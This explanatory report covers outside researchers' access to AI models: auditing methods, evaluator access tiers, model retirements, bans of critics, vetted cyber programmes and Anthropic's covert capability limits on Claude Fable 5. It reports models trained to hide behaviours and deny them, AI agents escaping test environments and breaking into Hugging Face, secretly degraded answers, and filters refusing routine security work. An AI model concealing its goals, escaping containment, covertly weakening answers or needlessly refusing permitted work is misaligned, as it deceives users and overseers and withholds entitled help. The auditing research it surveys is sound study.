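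Casper and colleagues mainly argue that white-box access can give stronger evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can argue that a model doesn't adapt to users' politics only by collecting examples in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may not be representing the user's politics at all, which would be a reason to expect it to behave the same way on prompts nobody has tried. This inference is uncertain because a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

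Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box methods find failures more efficiently, because an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt will push a model towards a bad answer. They note that Google took a different view in 2021. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

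More recent experiments give some support to both sides. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was further trained not to confess to it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

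When the agent could only chat with the models, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting or changing the models' internals did worse. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One of them, meant to push the models towards honesty, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

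This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that auditors with deeper access will automatically find more. It is weaker evidence on whether deeper access helps skilled auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent overlooked or misread, and a better investigator might have used it. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they released the models and code, so others can repeat the comparison.

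The results are less encouraging for researchers with only an ordinary account. The three most successful tools had to make the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the investigator chose, which commercial chat services often don't allow. The chat-only agent, the closest match to an ordinary account, failed in almost two-thirds of its attempts even though every model had something to find. It did much better on behaviour that showed up in normal conversation. It identified models with an animal-welfare agenda in 60 of 64 attempts, but those that deferred too readily to users in only 17.

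*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that researchers had deliberately given a bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that showed their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Ordinary access therefore seems to work best on flaws that a model displays openly.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues built on the case for more access by proposing a scale of access levels for evaluators testing dangerous capabilities. Each level adds to the one before. The scale was meant partly to clarify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to provide.

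| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | Claimed benefit | Main security cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Query it before release; use helpful-only versions and versions saved during training; read raw reasoning; switch filters off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; safeguards and how well they perform; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses | An evaluator could misuse an unfiltered model |
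| AL2 | Also fine-tune it without restrictions; see token probabilities; change how it picks tokens; see the filters' responses | Also tool and inference settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | More targeted and reliable tests; better estimates of hidden abilities | Probabilities can reveal the model's architecture; methods of bypassing safeguards could leak |
| AL3 | Also see and change its internals; train it towards goals of their own design; examine the filters directly | Also a breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Most accurate results; can check the company's claims | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model or reveal how the company trains it |

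Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the results. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements can manage the remaining risks. Under AL3, the weights could stay on the company's servers while evaluators worked through a special API or on site. When they wrote, no outside evaluators had tried white-box access to a closed model.

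Even the lowest level of access gives researchers much more than a paying customer gets. A researcher with $1,000 in credits gets no unfiltered version of the model, no raw reasoning and no statement from the company about its own tests, and can't begin until the model is on sale. Limits on how many requests customers can send may also keep them from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

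Invited evaluators often get less than AL1 access too, mainly because they are given too little time. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues believe that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail.

The scale is a limited guide to independent criticism because it covers evaluators a company has agreed to work with and concerns dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. A sociologist studying how a chatbot affects lonely users would find usage data far more useful than activations, but no level of the scale includes usage data.

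### When the model disappears

Other researchers can check a published result only if they can run the same model. If they get a different result from a newer model, they can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models behave differently.

In an early case in 2023, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code, that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and probably more relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex for a limited period, but it didn't explain who would qualify, how long they would wait or when the extra time would end. It recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, which would not have helped anyone trying to repeat an experiment on Codex.

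Notice periods are longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 and o3 would shut down on 11 December. On 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice instead of the promised six, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its announcement page. Customers can ask the sales team about paying for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a research grant is unlikely to cover the cost.

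Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on sale in September 2025, and Anthropic gave notice a year later and retired it on 30 November 2026. A study begun when the model was new could easily still have been awaiting publication when the model was retired. Anthropic lists among its policy's disadvantages that "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point.

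Even with the right version of a model, a study can be hard to repeat. Researchers used to lower a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so that repeated runs would give nearly the same answer. Anthropic removed temperature and two similar settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and OpenAI doesn't allow temperature changes while its GPT-6 models are reasoning. Anyone repeating a study on these models has to compare averages over many answers, which costs more.

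Claude Opus 3 is the one exception to Anthropic's retirements. The company retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to API users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to approve these requests liberally. It adds that the cost of keeping old models running grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it makes no promise to keep other models available in the same way.

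## Have companies refused or cut off access to their critics?

A company that refuses or suspends one person's access may be reacting to something that person did or said, whereas retiring a model affects every researcher at once. Since 2020, seven cases involving identified people bear on whether AI companies refuse or suspend their critics, and researchers have reported others anonymously. The companies explained few of these decisions, so most of the evidence is about their timing and how the company treated other people who did the same thing.

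### OpenAI and GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded two AI companies, was a critic of OpenAI's models before the company began letting selected users try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. In February 2020, he described the knowledge of systems like GPT-2 as "spotty and pointillistic". He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, later asked for research access to GPT-3 and did not get it. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, they wrote that OpenAI "put us off indefinitely despite repeated requests" while giving the media wide access. They called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. They reported no explanation from OpenAI, and "put us off" suggests that the company never formally refused, although they wrote elsewhere that it had.

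OpenAI had an ordinary reason to be slow. Its academic programme was heavily oversubscribed and favoured work on fairness and representation, whereas Marcus and Davis wanted to test common sense. Other people with access also published unflattering results, including Abid and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 had an anti-Muslim bias. But the company could make exceptions quickly, and the researcher in Shevlane's thesis who complained on Twitter had access the next day. OpenAI may have preferred journalists because it wanted publicity for a product it would soon charge for, which would be favouritism but not punishment. The case remains ambiguous because OpenAI gave no reason.

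Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 anyway, through Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access and ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, from 9 prompts run once and 74 run twice, at two different settings for how randomly GPT-3 chose its words. Marcus and Davis marked 71 tests as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. In one failure, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" when it had to continue a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

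Critics of the experiment objected to how Marcus and Davis had chosen the prompts. The two had first tested their ideas on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of those, so the game's success rate is unknown. Some of the marking is also harsh. When a diner with no spoon tried to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses and then asked a neighbour to share a spoon, Marcus and Davis marked the answer as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

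They disclosed the selection themselves, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using the collection to measure progress. The objection therefore rules out using the collection to estimate how often GPT-3 failed. Their main argument is that users cannot know in advance which wording will get a sensible answer. The objection weakens this argument less, because a handful of bad answers to simple questions is enough to support it.

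The objection also has no bearing on OpenAI's motive, because the company had put Marcus and Davis off before they ran the tests. If anything, the lack of access made the tests worse. Marcus and Davis wrote that it limited them to a small number of examples, and AI Dungeon let people try prompts without an OpenAI account. But not recording the prompts they discarded was their own mistake.

### Midjourney's bans

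The strongest case concerns Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. On 21 December 2023, Midjourney released a test version of its V6 image generator. Someone sent Southen a picture of the Joker made with it, and he found it almost identical to a frame from the 2019 film. He opened an account, tried other films and posted the results on X.

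Southen told Plunkett, in *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*, that Midjourney banned him within 12 hours and changed its terms of service overnight without telling users. Marcus, who contacted Southen almost immediately, wrote at the time that Midjourney had "retaliated" by revoking Southen's privileges and wiping his history.

Marcus and Southen then worked together, and report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that they found hundreds of recognisable film and game characters in two weeks, often without naming the film. In the end, the single word "screencap" was enough to produce pictures closely resembling film frames. Southen needed new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. In the 2025 interview, he said that he was banned three times, that Midjourney never told him why, and that months later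 its chief executive, David Holz, offered him $100 to read books about an AI utopia.

Midjourney's new terms barred customers from using the service to try to violate other people's copyright, under threat of legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen point out that this could rule out testing for copyright problems. Longpre and colleagues quote another passage, in which Midjourney warned that if customers knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

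Midjourney may have banned Southen over copyright infringement rather than his criticism. He was deliberately producing images that looked like copyrighted films, and Midjourney's terms already mentioned infringement before the change. The later bans add little to the evidence from the first, because companies commonly ban people who open a new account after losing one. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses.

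Midjourney's ban on Southen still looks more like retaliation than routine enforcement. It came within hours of his posts, and Midjourney tightened the relevant terms at about the same time. Other users reproduced the overall finding within two days, yet Marcus and Southen report bans only against Southen. Midjourney also had a motive, since artists were already suing it and his pictures were the kind of evidence that film studios could use. Marcus and Southen ran similar tests on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, through Microsoft's Bing and got similar results. They mention no ban there, but they saw signs that OpenAI was blocking particular prompts instead.

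The account comes almost entirely from Southen and Marcus. Longpre and colleagues also tell it, but Southen co-wrote their paper, so their version is not independent confirmation. If Midjourney meant to suppress the findings, it did not succeed, since the pictures featured prominently when Disney and Universal sued the company for copyright infringement in 2025. Plunkett also found the report cited several times in letters between Disney and Midjourney.

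A few weeks after Southen's bans, Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada. He had been making pictures for a book when the prompt "dystopian resort" produced nudity, which Midjourney's rules forbid. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* describes how its reporters worked with him and easily got nude images from the prompt "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Boucher had lost his account, and Midjourney gave him no reason. Boucher wrote that the press report "presumably" caused the ban.

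The timing of Boucher's ban makes retaliation plausible, but the case is ambiguous. He had produced forbidden images, so Midjourney could have been applying its rules, although its guidelines accepted that prompts would sometimes produce such images by accident and asked users to delete them. An automatic ban is not very likely, because The Daily Dot opened an account to check his findings and its prompts about beach parties did not set off the filters. The publicity may well have drawn somebody's attention to Boucher's account, but a moderator who learned from the press that he had been publishing nude images could have banned him for the images, not for exposing the flaw.

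An earlier Midjourney ban is more simply explained by the company's content rules. In 2023, Justin Brown, a video editor and political satirist, made realistic fake photographs of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Joe Biden cheating on their partners. According to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023), Brown wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. The Daily Dot reports that Midjourney removed his account for violating its policies. A company with any rules about images of real people would probably object to these pictures, whatever their purpose. The case shows that Midjourney made no exception for images meant as a warning, which is a less serious charge than banning Brown because he gave one.

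### Suspensions without details

Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts "in the course of public interest research", Midjourney most often. Longpre's team gave no total and withheld the details of most cases to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity.

This is the only evidence of such suspensions at the first three companies, and it is hard to use. The 23 authors included many of the people who tested AI models for a living, so they were well placed to hear about suspensions. But the paper argues for protecting researchers from suspension, so it is not a neutral source. Without the details, outsiders cannot check whether a suspended researcher had criticised the company, had only sent prompts that broke its rules, or had accidentally triggered an automatic filter.

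The wording points towards the second or third. The accounts were suspended during research, and the paper's main complaint is that companies' rules against harmful prompts affect researchers as well as criminals. A company that enforces such a rule against a researcher may do real damage without knowing the person is a critic. Longpre and colleagues wrote that these policies restrict the scope of safety research "whether intentional or not".

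### Terms that reach critics

Some companies have used their terms to reserve the power to act against critics, or have argued for it in court, without cutting anyone off. For example, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in 2023 under a licence that, according to Longpre and colleagues, ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A novelist who found her own passages in the model's answers and used them as evidence in a lawsuit would lose the right to run the model, though the clause doesn't affect researchers who only publish papers.

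The clause probably exists to discourage lawsuits rather than research, and Longpre and colleagues give no example of Meta using it. Still, a critic's findings about copyright are quite likely to end up in court, as Southen's did. The clause shows how a licence can bind a critic even after they have downloaded the weights.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Its evidence included near-verbatim copies of its articles that GPT-4 had written when prompted with their opening words. In early 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the suit and alleged that the newspaper had hacked its product to get those copies. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a warning to researchers, because US law allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation.

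OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT was a defendant's argument in a lawsuit. It had a fair point behind it, since the harm from copied articles depends partly on whether ordinary users would ever see them. Marcus and Southen, who were impressed by the newspaper's evidence, also called such outputs existence proofs, which show that copying can happen but not how often. But the newspaper had obtained the answers by typing prompts, which is how most outsiders test a closed model. If that counts as hacking, so does much of the research on these models. The New York Times could pay lawyers to contest the allegation, but a graduate student who got a letter making the same allegation probably could not.

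In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. Within days, users who had tried to make it reveal the full text posted emails in which OpenAI told them to stop or risk losing access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for AI models at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered safety testing. OpenAI had already said that it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage.

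These emails are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to restrict research that interested outside testers, but not that it was retaliating against critics. Users reported getting them after certain kinds of prompts, whether or not they had criticised anything, and the emails only threatened a loss of access.

Rules against this kind of testing have since spread. X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, explicitly banned "jailbreaking" in terms that took effect on 15 January 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). A well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator noticed the change.

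### Cases from late 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. Fortune (2024) reports that they had joined as "testers" and "creative partners" but came to think OpenAI wanted them for publicity. They complained that the company controlled and approved everything they made. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, they objected that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid work for a company worth $150 billion.

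Three hours after artists leaked access to Sora in protest, OpenAI shut off early access for all the artists in the programme. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports around 20 leakers, so most of the people who lost access had not taken part. It is impossible to tell for certain whether OpenAI was reacting to the protest or the leak, but almost any company would close a leaked test of an unreleased product, even if the leakers had praised it. The artists' complaint that OpenAI had to approve every output is more relevant to criticism than the shutdown. If the complaint was accurate, testers could not have published an unflattering video without the company's consent.

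The cases from 2026 mostly involve customers who build things with AI models. In April, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent platform OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI. Its email cited "suspicious signals" and a breach of the usage policy. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that Steinberger had his account back the same day. Anthropic did not explain the suspension publicly. Earlier that week, it had announced that it was barring third-party agent platforms because of the load on its systems, and Steinberger thought he had set off the ban by testing a way to keep OpenClaw working with Claude. A technical trigger or a commercial dispute explains the suspension better than his opinions do, especially since Anthropic reversed it so quickly.

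A similar suspension hit a firm with no history of criticizing Anthropic. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Anthropic told the company by email that automated systems had detected violations and staff had reviewed them, but it did not identify the rule. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted about it on X and Anthropic restored the accounts, apparently after finding a false positive. If Molina had been a prominent critic of Anthropic, the same events would have looked very much like retaliation.

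The most recent complaint by a researcher came in November 2026 from Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Russian technology site iXBT reported it in *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей* (2026). Shao was using a strong open model to generate training examples for another model, and Claude to submit the jobs and analyse the results. He says Anthropic's safety system classified this as an attempt to build a competitor, moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, closed his sessions and blocked him when he tried to run fine-tuning.

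Shao then publicly accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of double standards, in a post with more than 277,000 views. By Shao's account, the restrictions came before the criticism, so the criticism cannot have caused them. Anthropic had not commented, and Shao's description is the only evidence. Limits on people who might be building rival models differ from limits on critics, though a researcher subject to either loses access.

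OpenAI also fired three of its safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Because the three were employees, this isn't a case of an outside critic losing access.

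### Critics who kept their access

Many people have published damaging findings about closed models and carried on working. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers were nervous about attacking OpenAI's models, but that the company was often lax about enforcing its policy. Most of the research they knew of was on Llama 2, which needs no account, or on OpenAI's models. They cite more than a dozen papers that describe ways around safeguards, including prompts in languages with little training data and fine-tuning through the companies' own APIs. Several of the people who wrote those papers also co-wrote the safe harbour proposal. They would have been likely targets if OpenAI had been systematically removing people who embarrassed it.

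OpenAI even changed a policy because of its critics. A safe harbour is a promise not to act against researchers who work in good faith under stated rules. Several companies offered one in early 2024 for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Longpre and colleagues sent OpenAI an early draft of their paper, which criticised these promises as too narrow. In response, OpenAI extended its own promise to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It had not answered their email about exemptions from its usage policy.

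The change is good evidence that OpenAI did not treat this group as enemies, but it was a limited concession. Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the new wording unclear, and a promise not to sue does not stop a company from suspending an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. In March 2024, more than 100 experts signed an open letter asking for broader protection and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications. One purpose, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), was to ease the worry that companies would select their own evaluators.

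Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, is a more recent critic who kept his access. In June 2026 he called Anthropic "anti-science" after the company secretly limited how well Claude Fable 5 helped with AI research (Fortune, 2026). Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert wrote that it was now simple enough to test Fable in his own work and tell whether he was restricted. He still objected to the limits, but they applied to a type of work and not to him personally.

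These examples are biased, because people who lost access early, or never got it, had less to publish. They still rule out the strongest version of the accusation, that researchers who criticise an AI company usually lose access to its models.

### How many cases show retaliation

Retaliation is the most likely explanation in only one of the seven cases, Southen's. OpenAI's treatment of Marcus and Davis and Midjourney's ban of Boucher are ambiguous. For Brown, the Sora testers, Steinberger and Shao, something other than criticism better explains the company's decision. There is no internal document or admission in any of the seven cases, so even the judgement about Southen is an inference from timing and motive.

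Three of the seven cases, including the strongest, involve Midjourney, which had no researcher access programme and whose banning policy included the line "We are not a democracy." They are weak evidence about how larger providers behave. None of the seven concerns Google. The unpublished suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection could strengthen or weaken the evidence that companies cut off critics, if the researchers ever described them.

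In many cases it is unclear whether a company banned a tester for criticism or for breaking its rules, partly because the research itself tends to break them. A tester who shows that a filter fails has usually produced an image or answer that the filter should have blocked, and the company can ban the tester for that alone. The timing will look suspicious whether or not the ban is retaliation, since testers usually publish soon after sending the prompts.

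Companies also suspend so many accounts that some critics will lose theirs by accident. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans from users of every kind and reversed the ban in about 1,700 cases (3.3%), or roughly nine a day. The low share could mean that Anthropic is usually right or that its appeals process seldom corrects errors, and these totals don't show which is true.

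A specific reason would settle some of these cases, or at least give the critic something to dispute. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that only two of seven companies, Google and Inflection, gave users any justification for enforcing their policies. After Midjourney banned Boucher, he wrote to the company's only email address and invoked Canadian privacy law to ask for the reason and for the data it held on him. He had received no reply when The Debrief published its story.

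## For what other reasons is access withheld, and can the motive be told from outside?

AI companies also turn people away to stop criminals from misusing a model, to keep rivals from copying it, to avoid helping other developers build powerful AI, and because governments tell them to. A researcher blocked for one of these reasons often sees the same error message or closed account as a critic the company wanted to silence.

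### Misuse and the vetted tiers

The providers' best argument is that they can't read a person's intentions from a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which a programmer might send to fix the flaws and a thief might send to exploit them. Research on jailbreaks has the same problem, because a model that writes malware for a researcher has still produced malware.

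The possible harm has grown as models have improved. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, and the company planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a company removed the filters for everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could get unfiltered access by making the same claim.

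OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with access tiers for vetted security specialists. OpenAI began checking applicants' identities in February 2026, and in August it divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue level and a more permissive Red level. OpenAI said that by late November Blue members got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but only Red members got fewer from Astra. Individuals had to be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key.

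Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, offers organisations three tiers of access but lets independent researchers apply only for one, Defense Access. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It may turn down applicants whose main work isn't defensive, whose identity it can't confirm, or who operate where a government might force them to hand over their access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new applicant for the top tier with the US government, and it can "review, narrow, or withdraw" any grant of access.

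Vetting can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's filters blocked one morning and the company verified within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks or published reports of software flaws. That criterion would help an established critic more than an unknown student.

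People without verification have had trouble with ordinary work. In April 2026, Claude's filters blocked a request from the security researcher Helton for help finding patterns in new settings of Git, a common programming tool (*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, 2026). By August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, had told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI was choosing who got the more permissive model, and it is hard to see how a vetted tier could work otherwise.

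These programmes have a more basic limit for critics, which is that they serve people who protect computer systems rather than people who study AI models. OpenAI expects requests to concern systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and Anthropic describes its programme as "built for defense". Someone who wants to measure how much Claude would help a burglar, or compare two companies' filters, may not qualify for either programme. Both companies also still apply their usage policies to members.

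### The August 2026 revocation

OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red levels on 10 August 2026. About nine days later, some individuals who had already passed its checks lost access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing it after more than a month, with no email or warning. Support staff blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and told this person to apply again. The new application produced a message that OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support without learning their status or why it had changed.

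On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, and apologised for its error. The wording suggests that OpenAI had approved these people by mistake and then removed them deliberately, which would explain why reapplying failed. By late November, OpenAI had added that Daybreak isn't available in every region, so it may have approved people in countries that the programme didn't cover. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this on the page.

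Nobody in the thread mentions having criticised OpenAI, and removing a group of strangers at once would be an odd way to punish anyone. But in August the verification process didn't allow retries or appeals. In November, support staff still couldn't override a decision or describe the checks behind it, and a critic whom OpenAI removed on purpose would have got the same replies.

### Rivals

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer reproduce some of a competitor's work at a fraction of the cost. Companies have good evidence that it happens. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Security* news page includes a 30 September post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

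Rules against distillation can catch researchers, because someone who collects 30,000 answers to search for a rare failure may look to the provider like someone building a training set. Outsiders can't easily judge how large the threat from distillation is. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to call out Chinese companies for distillation, but had shared too few facts for people to fully believe its claims.

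Companies also cut off customers because of who owns them. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding assistant that OpenAI was reportedly buying. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice. According to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*, Windsurf then removed direct access to the affected Claude models for free users and people trying out its paid plan.

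OpenAI gave Cursor, another coding tool, much longer notice. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and refused to supply future models in the meantime. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, which explains the timing of its decision.

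OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and widened access to Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a stock market listing.

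Anthropic cut off Windsurf because a rival was buying it. But after SpaceX, which sells the rival chatbot Grok, bought Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor. This may be because Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centres, for $1.25 billion a month according to a TechCrunch report cited by Clubic. Commercial interests explain the difference better than criticism does, so anyone who sees a company treat similar customers unequally should look for a business reason before suspecting revenge.

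### The limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos models, which it had previously considered too dangerous to release. When its filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic described another safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document on the model's safety. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models, and would not be visible to users.

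Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answers: changing the prompt before the model received it, using steering vectors (sets of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction), or applying a small amount of extra training that changes only a few of the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic across all users, but someone who builds training systems for a living could have encountered it every day.

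Anthropic said it imposed the limits for safety, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without similar safeguards. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's later explanation for keeping the limits secret. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and interfere with fewer legitimate requests, which let the company release the model sooner. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the secrecy left users unable to check how often the safeguard made a mistake.

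AI researchers protested within hours. Lambert accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict cybersecurity and biology, and mainly objected that this safeguard misled people about the quality of the answers. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic team leader, complained that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Futurism reports that Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an AI startup, told Wired that Anthropic seemed not to trust anyone else to do AI research. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics expected the limits, and especially the secrecy, to hinder academic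 research.

About a day after the release, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. It also warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the new filters. The restriction stayed, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

The limits would have helped Anthropic whether it wanted to slow a dangerous race or protect its lead, so the rule alone can't show which motive mattered more. Howard's point suggests commercial self-interest, since Anthropic exempted itself. But a company that sincerely trusted its own safeguards more than other companies' would also have exempted itself.

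### Why a hidden downgrade is worse than a refusal

A researcher who gets a misleading answer because of a hidden downgrade may publish it, whereas one who is openly refused knows that the answer is missing.

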